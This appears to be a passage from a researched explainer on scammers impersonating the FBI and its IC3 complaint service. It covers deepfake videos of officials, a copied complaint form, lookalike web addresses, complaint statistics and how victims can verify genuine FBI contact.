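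The 16.4% is a share of all participants, including those who never picked up the phone. Just over half of the 203 people who spoke to the caller cooperated, and that figure is more relevant to a victim who has already replied to a fake agent. But nobody asked the participants for money, and a person could count as cooperating merely by confirming that they had not changed their account. The experiment measured willingness to deal with a false official, and some of those who cooperated would surely have refused to pay.

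The three groups differed in a few respects:

| | Did not engage (441) | Sceptical (97) | Not sceptical (106) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam awareness, from 1 to 7 (higher means less aware) | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.55 |
| Financial literacy, share of questions correct | 74.7% | 80.0% | 72.8% |
| Dementia | 14.3% | 4.1% | 14.2% |
| Had reported being a fraud victim | 8.5% | 12.6% | 6.7% |

Low awareness of scams was the most consistent predictor. After the researchers excluded people with dementia, the unsceptical group was still less aware of scams, but the differences in financial literacy and general cognition were no longer statistically significant. The gap in awareness was under half a point on a seven-point scale, too small to predict who would cooperate.

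Age, sex, education, income, trust and loneliness made no detectable difference, but DeLiema and colleagues found that lonelier people paid scammers more often. Loneliness may matter more in a fraud that offers company over weeks or months than in one short call supposedly from a government office, though neither study tested this.

The figures on past victims are the most relevant to recovery scams. Of the 19 people who took part in a call and had previously reported being defrauded, 7 cooperated, a lower share than the 106 of 203 among everyone who spoke to the caller. With so few past victims, the difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that they will believe anything. However, the caller offered them nothing they particularly wanted, and a promise to return their lost money might have had a different result.

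Yu and colleagues also found that 12 of the 17 people who called the number themselves cooperated, compared with 94 of the 186 who answered a call. This is consistent with the idea that approaches like Quin's work by getting the victim to make contact, but with only 17 callers, the difference could again be due to chance.

The results are harder to apply to social media because the experiment did not include it. The analysis rests on phone calls, which are also the main method in the government impersonation complaints the FBI summarized in September 2026. The closest equivalent to the Messenger link was the link in the emails, which 8 of the 143 people who opened an email clicked. That rate is low, but the emails came from an unknown agency, while the fake agent sends the link to someone they are already talking to. The website had 246 visits in total, but the researchers could match only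 20 participants to them because most visitors did not enter their access code.

The participants were also mostly white and well educated, and much older than most people on Facebook. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), which uses 2020 as its baseline, reports that these scams affect people of all ages. But an experiment on people in their eighties cannot show how a 40-year-old would respond to a message from an "agent".

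Yu and colleagues think that real scammers would do better than their caller in Chicago did, because real scammers apply more pressure and use the names of real agencies. Using a real name may help less when the agency is IC3, because a victim who looks up its website will find a warning about impersonators on the home page. A scammer who knows how much the victim lost, and when the victim threatened to report it, also has an advantage that the Chicago caller lacked.

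## AI-generated videos and the fake complaint website

The video scheme gets victims to contact the scammers. An AI-generated video on social media shows a senior FBI leader urging fraud victims to file a complaint. Viewers who follow the link reach a site that looks like IC3's and fill in a short form. The site then displays a reference number and a promise that someone will be in touch. Infosecurity Magazine adds that the operators went on to collect more data, which is plausible, but the FBI did not report it.

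The FBI does ask fraud victims to file complaints with IC3, so even someone who knows the bureau's normal advice might find nothing odd in what the official says. But a viewer who can't tell whether the video is fake can still avoid the scam by checking where the link leads.

### How deepfakes work

*What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of cloning a voice. Text-to-speech software reads out any script in the target's voice. Voice conversion makes a recording of an actor sound like the target while keeping the actor's words and timing. Both need only a short sample of the target's speech.

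Lip-syncing software takes existing footage of a person and redraws the mouth to match a new soundtrack. The program that Pasternak and colleagues used needed several minutes of video of the target. Scammers may struggle to find that much footage of a private individual, but senior officials give speeches and interviews.

A face swap puts the target's face on another person in a video and keeps that person's head movements and surroundings. One photograph of the target can be enough. Some newer systems need no footage. Google's Veo 3, for example, generates a clip from a written description, including lip-synced speech, according to Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*.

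Scammers can also swap faces live on video calls. The software finds the scammer's face in each webcam frame, replaces it with the face of the person being impersonated, in the same position, and blends the edges. It then sends the result to the video-call app as if it came from an ordinary camera. According to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026), this takes one public photo, a consumer graphics card and a few minutes of setup. For some public figures, scammers can download a ready-made model.

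The FBI does not say which method produced the video of its official.

### Public videos, live calls and private clips

The July alert lists three uses of AI-generated video in fraud but gives an example of only one, public promotion, in which a single clip can reach thousands of people. Scammers can make many versions and post the most convincing one, and viewers cannot ask the official in the video a question.

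Scammers use deepfakes in live video calls to pose as company executives, law enforcement officers or other authority figures. The software has to keep up with the conversation, which makes mistakes more likely, but a deepfake that can answer questions is also more persuasive. Firc and colleagues cite a widely reported case in which an employee transferred $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer.

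Scammers also send private clips to convince victims that an online contact is a real person. A fake agent on Messenger could send a short greeting that includes the victim's name. The clip would seem personal, but the scammer could have made it as carefully as a public video. A live call would not prove the agent is real either, since scammers can fake that too.

### Hands, shadows and voices

The FBI tells people to look for distorted hands or feet, unrealistic faces, odd glasses or jewellery, inaccurate shadows, unnatural movements and lag on calls. It says in the same alert that AI-generated content is "often difficult to identify".

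Some of these signs appear only in certain kinds of fake. A lip-synced video of an official keeps the real hands, shadows and glasses from the original footage, and a face swap keeps the actor's real hands. Distorted hands are mostly a sign of clips that software generated from scratch, so finding nothing wrong with the hands rules out only those clips.

Several recent studies measured how often people recognise fakes. Pasternak and colleagues used clips much like the FBI's example, showing each of 80 people 30 clips of American politicians and newscasters talking. Half the clips were real. The researchers altered the rest with tools available in early 2025 and discarded any with obvious faults. Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, showed each of 195 adults aged 21 to 40 four clips of public figures, with deepfakes taken from YouTube and other public sources. In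 *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether the speaker in a video was the person named.

Other researchers tested a single technique or videos of different subjects. *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026) includes a test of lip-synced videos with ten people. Sarfraz and colleagues showed 87 people silent clips of historical, cinematic and natural scenes. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 20 reviewers labelled real and generated videos of crises.

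| Study | Fakes tested | Fakes recognised | Real clips recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasternak and colleagues, 31 hearing people | Altered face, voice or both | 87.1% | 88.8% |
| Pasternak and colleagues, 49 deaf or hard-of-hearing people | Altered face, voice or both | 82.5% | 70.3% |
| *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* | Impostors presented as a named person | 73.3% | 88% |
| Chen and Goh | Public figures talking | 72% | 79% |
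| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Crisis scenes | 60.3% | 71.9% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Scenes generated from text | 43% | 64% |
| *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* | Lips matched to different speech | 35% to 37% | 91.6% |

People recognised most of the fakes in the larger studies of talking faces, so the FBI's advice to look closely has some value. But results vary widely for lip-syncing, perhaps the most obvious way to fake an official's speech. The ten people in the small test caught little more than a third of the lip-synced fakes, while participants in Pasternak and colleagues' study caught 81.5%. The larger study deserves more weight, but success clearly depends heavily on which clips the researchers choose.

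Better software also makes fake videos harder to spot. In the crisis study, reviewers recognised 68.6% of the videos from open-source generators, 52.9% of those from closed commercial ones, and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?*, accuracy fell to about 54% on the more difficult clips. People would therefore probably do worse with videos made now than they did in the study that used early-2025 tools, where scores were high.

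The tests also gave viewers advantages that they would lack on social media. Participants knew that some clips might be fake, and in several studies they could replay them. Pasternak and colleagues point out that people scrolling through a feed get no such warning. Viewers' confidence is also not much of a guide to their accuracy. Chen and Goh's participants rated their confidence at 3.56 out of 5 for deepfakes and 3.57 for real videos, although they were wrong more often about the deepfakes.

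Chen and Goh asked participants which cues they had used, and report an accuracy on deepfakes of 84% for facial appearance, 58% for the background and 48% for production quality. These figures appear to be a mistake. Each one equals the share of the 390 deepfake judgements in which participants ticked that cue. For instance, they ticked facial appearance 327 times, which is 84% of 390. The same is true of all nine cues, for real videos as well as deepfakes. The figures seem to show how often participants ticked each cue, not how well it worked, so we can't use them to judge whether the FBI lists the right signs.

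The FBI also advises people to listen closely to tone and word choice, but warns that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that people in listening tests mistook a clone for the real speaker in about four out of five cases, and recognised AI-generated voices as artificial in only about 60% of cases. Some AI-generated faces seem even more human than real ones, but *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) concludes that cloned voices do not yet. A clone can deceive people without seeming more human than a real voice, especially when few viewers know how the official normally sounds.

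Some people can't use this advice. When Pasternak and colleagues altered only the sound, hearing participants recognised 90.3% of the fakes, but deaf participants without cochlear implants recognised 41.2%. When both sound and picture were fake, the same deaf participants recognised 85%, about the same share as the other participants.

### Detection software and live calls

*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found that people distinguished fake videos from real ones more reliably than software did. The study tested 271 people and ten detectors, designed between 2018 and 2023, on silent five-second clips. It scored both by AUC, a measure of how reliably a person or detector rates fakes as more suspicious than real clips. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. The detectors averaged between 50 and 72, depending on the model, and the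 people scored 93.

That score overstates how well a single person would do, because the researchers averaged many viewers' ratings of each clip. Even with averaging, viewers identified only 47.5% of the most realistic fakes. They tended to find those fakes more suspicious than the real clips, with an AUC of 91, but often not suspicious enough to call them fake. Viewers did more than eight points better on high-resolution clips, so someone watching a compressed video on a phone would probably do worse.

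People and software failed on different fakes. People identified clips from one generator, AniFaceDiff, almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99, while the ten detectors averaged 49, about the same as chance. Newer detectors may do better, since the one in the lip-sync study identified about 94% of the fakes that had fooled most of the ten people. But in the crisis study, AI models trained to recognise generated video caught 70.5% of clips made from text alone and only 28.3% of those made from text plus the first and last frames. A detector's "real" result is therefore weak evidence that a suspicious video is genuine.

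Someone checking a live call can test more than someone checking a recording, because they can ask the caller to do something. Firc and colleagues recorded 108 sessions in which six people followed on-screen instructions, such as turning their head, smiling or covering part of their face. In a third of the sessions they appeared as themselves, and in the rest they used one of two live face-swap programs. A detector called UCF scored 88 when they sat still and 99 when the researchers averaged its results over all the movements. UCF also did best among the ten detectors that Hasan and colleagues tested, but it averaged only 72 there, so a detector's score in one test doesn't reliably predict its score in another.

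The experiment gives some support to the FBI's advice about lag. The median time to complete an instruction was 3.1 seconds without a face swap and 3.6 or 4.0 seconds with one, depending on the program. All six people took 0.2 to 1.6 seconds longer with the swap. But a computer measured these delays under controlled conditions. On an ordinary call, a slow internet connection could easily cause one just as long.

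Asking the caller to put a hand over their face is a less reliable test than it seems. One of the programs, FaceFusion, has a setting that keeps a hand visible in front of the false face. With that setting on, covering the face lowered the detector's score from 91 to 84. Turning the head seemed to make fakes easier to detect, but the test included only six people, so the improvement could be due to chance. The researchers did not test whether a person watching the call would notice anything.

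### What labels and watermarks can show

Viewers can look for evidence of where a video came from instead of looking for mistakes. Some AI companies add a watermark to everything their tools produce, either a visible logo or a hidden pattern that only special software can read. Veo 3 adds a hidden one called SynthID, according to Sarfraz and colleagues. The FBI lists watermarks among the things to look for.

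A watermark is good evidence that a particular tool made a video, but many tools don't add one, so a missing watermark is almost no evidence that the video is real. Pasternak and colleagues note that scammers who run generation software on their own computers avoid the controls that commercial services impose.

Provenance labels instead rely on a digitally signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed, which cameras and editing programs attach under a standard called C2PA. Pasternak and colleagues point out that this approach depends on widespread adoption, from a video's creation to its publication. If one app along the way discards the record, viewers see no label, even on a real video.

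A video with a valid label can also be part of a scam. If a scammer films an actor holding a false badge, the label can correctly show that the video is an unaltered camera recording. A scammer could also post a genuine speech by an FBI official next to a link to a fake website. A live call has no finished file to carry a label.

### The copied complaint form

The fake website in the FBI's example resembles IC3's in structure and content, but only the complaint form works. Every other link leads back to the home page. The fake form has five fields on one page, while the real one has seven steps. The comparison below is based on the FBI's July alert, IC3's form and the Department of Justice's *Report Fraud to the FBI* (2026), a guide to filling in the IC3 form.

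| | Copied form | Real form |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | Name, phone number and email address | Also requires a postal address |
| The money | Estimated loss | Total loss, with space for the dates, amounts and accounts of up to ten payments |
| The crime | Type of scam | A description of up to 3,500 characters, with space for technical evidence |
| The criminal | Nothing | Any known contact details |
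| Signature | None | Typed name, with a warning that false information can lead to prosecution |
| After submission | Reference number and a promise of contact | Submission ID and a copy of the complaint, after the complainant has accepted that IC3 will not contact them |

Both forms end with a number, so a number doesn't show that a form is real. A promise of contact is a better sign of a fake, because people must accept a statement that includes the words "I will not be contacted by the IC3" before filing a real complaint.

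The Department of Justice says the most important information in a complaint is the details of the payments and the scammer's contact information. Of these, the copied form asks only for the total loss. An investigator could do almost nothing with the answers, but a scammer learns from them how to reach the victim and how much the victim lost.

Someone who has never seen the real form may well prefer the fake. The Department of Justice tells people to fill out the real one on a laptop or desktop computer, not a phone or tablet, and to finish in one sitting because they can't save their progress. It also recommends writing their account in a separate document first. The fake form's five quick questions are much easier for a distressed person who has just followed a link on social media.

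The real form also includes a question about whether the complaint updates an earlier one, which could make the Messenger scheme more convincing. A victim who remembers the question may not be surprised when a fake agent asks for an update, although the real way to update a complaint is to submit a new one and answer "yes".

In September 2025, the FBI warned that copies of the IC3 site could collect names, contact details, home addresses and banking information. The form it described in July 2026 does not request home addresses or banking information. Someone who would refuse to enter a bank account number has less reason to abandon this form, and the scammer can ask for the number later.

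Suppose a woman enters her name, phone number and email address on the fake website, selects "cryptocurrency investment" and reports a $40,000 loss. Two days later, a man calls her by name, quotes her reference number and says he is investigating the theft of $40,000 in cryptocurrency. She is expecting the call, and everything he says matches what she remembers because she entered it on his website or the site gave it to her. He uses the type of scam to choose his story and the size of the loss to help decide what to charge, and he can email her forged documents while they talk.

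He can also make safe guesses, such as that she met the original scammer online, and she may take a correct guess as further evidence that he has read a file on her. None of this proves who he is, so she would have to check his identity through a separate channel.

The FBI did not describe such a call, but *FBI warns of threat actors spoofing the FBI crime complaint website* (2025), a post by the security company Moonlock, suggests much the same sequence. In Moonlock's version, the caller eventually asks for payment to recover the money. The post cites a Malwarebytes investigation in which scammers posing as FBI or IC3 staff told victims to buy "recovery software" or "extractor software". If a caller asks for a Social Security number instead, the request can be compared with the real form, which includes an instruction not to enter one anywhere.

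### How to read the website's address

Checking a site's appearance won't reliably expose a copy. Moonlock examined one at `practicinglawyer.net` in September 2025 and found that its makers seemed to have copied most of the original page's code. The phone numbers were also the FBI's own. Varonis' *The Fake Bureau of Investigation* (2025), a post by a data security company, describes near-exact replicas that included IC3's warning about people impersonating IC3. The FBI's advice to check the address would have helped against these, unlike its advice to avoid links with low-quality graphics.

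The end of a site's name, just before the first single slash in the address, identifies the owner. In `www.ic3.gov`, that part is `ic3.gov`, the registered name. Whoever controls the registered name can put other words and a dot in front of it. For example, the real complaint form is at `complaint.ic3.gov`, even though the FBI tells people to look for `www.ic3.gov`.

The same reading shows that two reported lookalikes are not .gov addresses. In `ic3-gov.com`, a hyphen replaces the dot, so "gov" is only part of a name registered under .com. In `ic3gov.org`, the dot before "gov" is missing and the real ending is .org.

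Familiar words at the beginning of a web address can be just as misleading. The FTC (2025) warned about `FTC.ReportFraud.site`, which displayed images of a supposed law firm that recovered money for fraud victims. The registered name is `ReportFraud.site`, and its owner added "FTC" in front. The agency's real reporting site is `reportfraud.ftc.gov`, which ends in the registered name `ftc.gov`. Anything after the first single slash, such as "/ic3.gov", is only the name of a page and does not identify the site's owner.

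The evidence that scammers used `ic3-gov.com` and `ic3gov.org` is weaker than for some other addresses. Dataconomy, a technology news site, reports that attackers registered both, and Varonis includes them in a list of 30. Neither provides evidence for the individual names, and the FBI's alerts about IC3 don't list any lookalike addresses. Varonis's list also includes `malicious-ic3.net`, a name that a scammer would be unlikely to choose. Varonis also says the FBI described a large increase in fake IC3 sites, but the September 2025 alert contains no such statement.

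The evidence is better for `icc3.live`, `ic3a.com` and `practicinglawyer.net`. The news site BleepingComputer found copies of the IC3 site at all three, according to SC Media's *FBI: IC3 site spoofing underway*. The last address doesn't resemble IC3's, so someone checking only for misspellings would miss it.

The FBI's *Threat Actors Spoofing FIFA Websites in Advance of the 2026 World Cup* (2026) lists spoofed addresses, including `filfa.org`, with an extra letter, `fifa-com.com`, with a hyphen where the dot should be, and `wvvw-fifa.com`, in which two v's imitate a w. People looking for FIFA's site have to know its exact address, because anyone can register a .com name. IC3's site is easier to check because its address ends in .gov, which only government organizations can register.

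Only US government organisations, including federal, state, local and tribal bodies, may register a .gov name. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which runs the .gov system, checks applicants. A scammer can register almost any unused .com or .org name within minutes, but would have to deceive that agency to get a .gov name. A .gov ending doesn't show that a site belongs to the FBI, so a visitor still has to look for `ic3.gov`, and to check it in the browser's address bar, because a link displayed as `ic3.gov` can lead somewhere else.

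The padlock that some browsers display is much weaker evidence. It generally means that the connection is encrypted and that the site has a certificate for the name in the address bar. The owner of `ic3-gov.com` can get a valid certificate for that name, often for free. Other people then can't easily read what the victim types, but the scammer still receives it. According to the banner at the top of IC3's home page, a lock means that the visitor has "safely connected to the .gov website", but that is true only if the address is a .gov address.

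Search engines can also lead people to fake sites. The FBI advises people to avoid "sponsored" results, because imitators often pay for them. An advertisement can appear above the real site, so a place at the top of the page doesn't show that a site is official. The FBI notes in its FIFA alert that an advertisement can also send people to a different address from the one it displays. Varonis adds that the small icon beside a result can be a copy of the FBI's logo.

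Skipping the advertisements isn't always enough. Moonlock found that `practicinglawyer.net` came first on Google for certain searches, and attributed this to the scammers' skill at search engine optimisation (designing a site to appear high in the ordinary results). Typing `www.ic3.gov` into the address bar, the FBI's main recommendation, avoids both the advertisements and the search results. A spelling mistake before the final dot is unlikely to lead to a scammer's site, because the scammer would need a .gov name, but typing .com instead of .gov is riskier.

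## What the complaint figures show

The FBI has not said how many people answered a fake agent on Messenger or filled in the copied complaint form. The closest figures it has published cover wider groups of complaints:

| What the FBI counted | Period | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation of IC3 | December 2023 to February 2025 | More than 100 | Not published |
| Recovery scams involving cryptocurrency | 2025 | 10,516 | $1.4 billion, possibly including earlier frauds |
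| Government impersonation | 2023 | 14,190 | $394.1 million |
| Government impersonation | 2024 | 17,367 | $405.6 million |
| Government impersonation | 2025 | 32,424 | $797.9 million |
| Law enforcement or government impersonation | January 2025 to July 2026 | Nearly 61,000 | More than $1.6 billion |

The FBI's count of IC3 impersonation averages about seven reports a month. In 2025, IC3 received nearly 900 complaints a month about recovery scams involving cryptocurrency, so people posing as IC3 were probably a small part of recovery fraud, at least until early 2025. The FBI's annual report mentions an increase in complaints about recovery scammers who pose as officials or recovery firms, but doesn't give the size of the increase.

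Reported losses to recovery scams are larger than the government impersonation total, so that total can't include all of them. Since IC3 has no crime type for recovery scams, analysts have to file them under other types. In *Consumer Protection*, testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Bagdoyan (2026) explains that analysts rely on the complainant's description because the form has no field for the type of crime. If someone loses money to a fake investment platform and then to a fake FBI agent, an analyst could reasonably choose investment fraud or government impersonation.

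The annual report lists 5,955 government impersonation complaints involving cryptocurrency, with losses of $281 million. These figures put a rough upper limit on the overlap with recovery scams. Even if all of these complaints were about recovery scams, about $1.1 billion of the $1.4 billion recovery scam total would fall under other crime types and be missing from the government impersonation figures. Adding the two totals could count some complaints twice.

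The recovery scam total is also incomplete because it covers only complaints involving cryptocurrency. It would exclude a victim who lost money by bank transfer and then paid a fake lawyer by gift card.

### What the $1.4 billion includes

The $1.4 billion in losses across 10,516 complaints averages about $133,000 per complaint. The FBI notes under its table that the losses may include money lost in the earlier scams, so this average may overstate what recovery scammers take from a typical victim. ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, repeated the $1.4 billion figure without this note.

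If a man loses $120,000 on a fake trading platform, then pays $6,000 to someone posing as an IC3 employee, and reports both losses, his complaint may show a loss of $126,000, less than 5% of which went to the recovery scammer. Another victim may report a $200,000 investment loss and a recovery offer they refused. The two complaints would show an average loss of $163,000, but the average loss to recovery scammers would be $3,000.

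The FBI doesn't separate the two losses, but its figures by age suggest that the first fraud accounts for most of the money. The averages below are each age group's losses divided by its number of complaints.

| Age | Average loss, recovery scams | Average loss, cryptocurrency investment fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | $36,100 | $20,000 |
| 20 to 29 | $26,800 | $25,400 |
| 30 to 39 | $50,400 | $48,100 |
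| 40 to 49 | $98,500 | $86,000 |
| 50 to 59 | $174,800 | $140,300 |
| 60 and over | $213,700 | $202,000 |

The two columns are close for every age group except the youngest, which had only 106 recovery scam complaints. One would expect this if most recovery scam complaints included an earlier investment loss. If they counted only the second payment, victims in their thirties and sixties would both have to pay recovery scammers about as much as investment scammers take from people their age, which seems unlikely when many have little money left.

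The gap between the columns does not measure the second loss either. Recovery scammers may prefer people who lost unusually large sums, and some of their victims first lost money to something other than an investment scam. A few very large losses can also raise an average substantially, and the FBI does not publish medians.

The figures may also count some losses twice. For example, a victim who reported an investment fraud in March and a recovery scam in June may have entered the same $120,000 in both complaints. The FBI says it removes duplicate losses "as much as possible".

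### Is government impersonation still increasing?

The FBI puts government impersonation losses at $797.9 million for 2025, almost twice the 2024 figure. Complaints rose by 87%. The average loss rose only slightly, from about $23,400 to $24,600, so total losses grew mainly because more people complained. People aged 60 and over made 27% of the complaints and reported 52% of the losses.

In its September 2026 alert, the FBI reported nearly 61,000 complaints from January 2025 to July 2026. Subtracting the 32,424 complaints for 2025 leaves about 28,600 for the first seven months of 2026.

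| Period | Complaints a month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | about 1,200 |
| 2024 | about 1,400 |
| 2025 | about 2,700 |
| January to July 2026 | about 4,100 |

The same subtraction for losses gives at least $800 million in seven months, already slightly more than in all of 2025.

These estimates assume that both sources count the same category. The annual report's category is "government impersonation", and the alert's is "law enforcement or government impersonation". IC3 defines the first broadly enough to include fake police officers, so the two are probably the same, but the FBI does not say so. If the alert used a wider definition, the subtraction would count some 2025 complaints as 2026 complaints. The increase would disappear if the wider definition had added about 6,100 complaints in 2025, or 19%. The FBI also warns that its statistics can change as investigations develop, so it may have revised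 the 2025 count by September.

Even if the categories match, complaints may not have kept rising during 2026. The 2,700 figure is a monthly average for 2025, so IC3 could already have been receiving 4,000 a month by that December. Monthly counts would show whether complaints kept rising, but the FBI has not published them.

Figures from the FTC suggest a smaller increase in 2025 than IC3's 97%. People reported losing about $920 million to government impersonators that year, up 17% from $789 million in 2024 (FTC, 2026). The number of reports rose 40%, which the FTC (2026) attributes partly to fake text messages about unpaid road tolls. The FBI also contributes complaints to the FTC's database, so the two sets of figures are not independent. Both agencies recorded an increase, but some of IC3's may reflect a change in where victims report or how analysts classify complaints.

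Whatever its size, the increase says little about recovery scams. Threats of arrest or prosecution account for most of the complaints behind the September alert, which also gives figures for several more specific schemes:

| Scheme, January 2025 to July 2026 | Complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed jury duty or court date | 6,833 | nearly $36 million | about $5,300 |
| Threats against medical practitioners | 3,322 | more than $37 million | about $11,100 |
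| Fake foreign officials threatening people with ties to their country | 1,809 | more than $140 million | about $77,400 |
| Expiring passport or licence | 496 | more than $348,000 | about $700 |

The FBI gives no figure for fake officials who offer to return stolen money. Their number could have doubled or halved without changing the total much.

### Complaints that mention AI

In 2025, 260 government impersonation complaints mentioned AI, or 0.8% of the complaints in that category. Their losses came to $7.1 million, or 0.9% of the category's total. Across all crime types, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, or 2.2%, with losses of $893 million. For investment fraud, the share was 6%.

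IC3 labels a complaint "AI Related" when the information in it refers to AI, so these figures don't measure how often scammers used AI. They could include somebody who bought a worthless "AI trading bot" from scammers who used no AI, but would miss victims who never suspected that the voice that fooled them was cloned.

The table also has an unexplained gap. The FBI says analysts can add the AI label only after choosing a crime type, and each complaint has just one type. The counts for all the types should therefore add up to 22,364, but they total 13,496. Some of the missing complaints may concern fake officials, so 260 could be too low even as a count of complaints that mention AI.

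The simplest explanation for the low figure is that few of these scammers used AI in 2025. Most of them make first contact by phone, and a caller who claims to be an officer the victim has never heard of doesn't need to clone anyone's voice. Such calls already worked before the current AI tools existed. Government Executive's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026) describes the increase as part of a wider surge "fueled by artificial intelligence-driven voice and messaging tools". But complaints rose by about 15,000 in 2025, so the 260 that mentioned AI account for less than 2% of the rise at most.

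The other explanation is that victims don't notice AI. People often fail to detect cloned voices, as listening tests by Barrington and colleagues showed, and they are even less likely to notice that software wrote or translated a message. In its annual report, the FBI compares the $632 million lost in investment complaints that mentioned AI with the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That doesn't follow from the figures, because the difference would be just as large if the other scammers had used no AI.

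To decide between the explanations, researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on victims noticing AI. They could take a random sample of complaints and ask each person whether they had seen the supposed official on video. If hardly anyone had, deepfake videos could not be common, however convincing they were. Researchers could then collect any recordings and test them for AI, allowing for the detection software's errors. If AI turned up in about 1% of cases, victims would seem to be noticing most of it, while a figure of 20% would mean they were missing nearly all of it.

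AI-written text would be harder to measure this way because it may leave no reliable trace. Files seized or leaked from call centres, like those from Georgia, could show which programs staff used and for what.

Deepfakes of officials were probably uncommon in the 2025 complaints, and AI-written messages were probably undercounted. The 2025 figures are a poor guide to the video scheme, which the FBI first described in July 2026. The September alert does not give the number of complaints that mentioned AI.

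### Frauds that IC3 never hears about

Most fraud victims do not report the fraud to any authority. Bagdoyan cites a 2015 Justice Department estimate that 15% report to law enforcement. The FTC (2025) cites survey research in which 4.8% of victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about businesses.

If 15% of victims of government impersonation had reported to IC3 in 2025, the 32,424 complaints would represent about 216,000 victims. The total would be about 675,000 if 4.8% had reported. Neither number is a sound estimate, because some complainants lost nothing and both percentages cover reports to many organisations, not only IC3. The 4.8% also comes mainly from frauds with small losses, and people who lose a lot may be more likely to report it.

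A study that compared customer records from nine FTC cases with complaints in the agency's database gives better evidence of how complaint rates vary with the size of the loss. The share of victims who had complained was 2.0% in cases where the average loss was under $1,000 and 6.7% in cases where it was higher. But the average loss was below $10,000 in all nine cases, while the average government impersonation complaint to IC3 in 2025 involved more than $20,000.

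Estimates of the total cost vary widely because of this uncertainty. People aged 60 and over reported losing about $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024, but the FTC estimates their actual losses at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion. Its estimate for all ages is as high as $195.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. GAO asked the FBI to work with other agencies on a single national estimate that included unreported fraud. The FBI declined, saying it did not want to divert law enforcement resources to the task.

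Nobody knows whether the same share of victims reports every year, so under-reporting could distort the trend. Publicity about fake officials could lead more people to complain, which may explain some of the increase since 2024.

Victims of a fake IC3 may be especially likely to go uncounted, because people who believe they are already dealing with the FBI have no reason to report to it. Those who fill in the copied form think they have filed a complaint, but IC3 has received nothing, so its figures omit both the original fraud and the new one. The delay may also make it too late for a bank to freeze the money.

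Some of these people will eventually realise what happened and report it properly. Others may never find out, especially if nobody calls them back, since a long silence also follows a real complaint. Neither the FBI's September 2025 alert about copied sites nor its July 2026 update gives the number of people who had tried to report a crime on one. The sites' operators could know how many forms they received, and investigators might find out by seizing the servers.

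## How to check whether a contact is really from the FBI

Any message that claims to come from IC3 is fake, so a victim can ignore it whatever it offers. According to the FBI's July alert, IC3 never contacts individuals, has no social media accounts, never charges to recover money and never refers anyone to a company that does.

This test doesn't work for the rest of the FBI, whose field agents contact complainants. Some of the bureau's older advice could lead someone to hang up on a real agent. In a March 2022 alert, the FBI wrote that any legitimate investigation would happen "in person or by official letter". Less than two years later, its agents were emailing and phoning fraud victims. The September 2026 update of the alert leaves that sentence out.

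The FBI as a whole has also used social media since 2008. An archived FBI list from the early 2010s has 36 official pages, some for individual field offices. The Department of Justice's *Social Media* page says the department and its component agencies, which include the FBI, still use numerous accounts, and lists Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Truth Social, X and YouTube. So an account in the name of a field office may be real. But the department describes these accounts as a way to publish news and information, which is very different from an "agent" discussing someone's case on Messenger.

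### Operation Level Up

The FBI also calls people who have never complained to it. In January 2024 it began Operation Level Up, a programme with the Secret Service that looks for people who are still sending money to cryptocurrency investment scams and tells them to stop. *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes* (Ward, 2025) reports how James Barnacle, an FBI deputy assistant director, explained the method to reporters. Investigators identify the digital wallets that collect the proceeds of fraud, then trace payments backwards using public transaction records and help from cryptocurrency companies. They also use IC3 complaints.

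According to the FBI's annual report, the programme notified 3,780 people in 2025, and 78% of them did not know they were being scammed. Nearly 3,000 people therefore had no reason to expect a call from the FBI. The bureau estimates that the notifications saved victims $225.9 million that year, or about $60,000 per person. The estimate depends on how much people would have sent without the call, which nobody can observe. One victim was about to cash out $750,000 from a retirement account, and another was going to sell her house to invest $500,000.

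Agents email first and then telephone, according to *The FBI is calling*, a WMAR-2 News report from Baltimore. Jason Merz, an agent who had contacted about 60 victims, said he had even called people at work. A woman the station calls Karen received one of the emails before she had sent all her money. She took it for a scam and eventually lost more than $3 million. The station does not say how much of that she sent after the email.

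Karen's suspicion was reasonable. The email was an unexpected message from a stranger who claimed to know about her finances, and a fake agent's message would look much the same. The person's requests are a more useful way to tell a real agent from a fake one. A Level Up agent wants the victim to stop paying. Barnacle said agents do not ask for money or personal information, or offer to keep a victim's money safe.

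Karen could also have acted on the warning without believing it came from the FBI. Pausing the payments for a few days while she checked would have done her little harm even if the email had been fake.

Barnacle added that an agent who calls will provide a way to verify their identity. The FBI's September 2026 alert tells people not to use contact information supplied by the caller. A person can follow both pieces of advice if the agent suggests looking up a field office and asking for the agent by name. A phone number or link from the caller only leads back to the same person.

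Requests for information are harder to judge than requests for money. The September alert says that officials never phone or text to ask for personal or sensitive information, but the FBI's *Frequently Asked Questions* page tells complainants to keep receipts, bills and chat transcripts because an agency that opens an investigation may request them directly. A complainant can hand over these records after confirming who is asking.

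### Calling the field office

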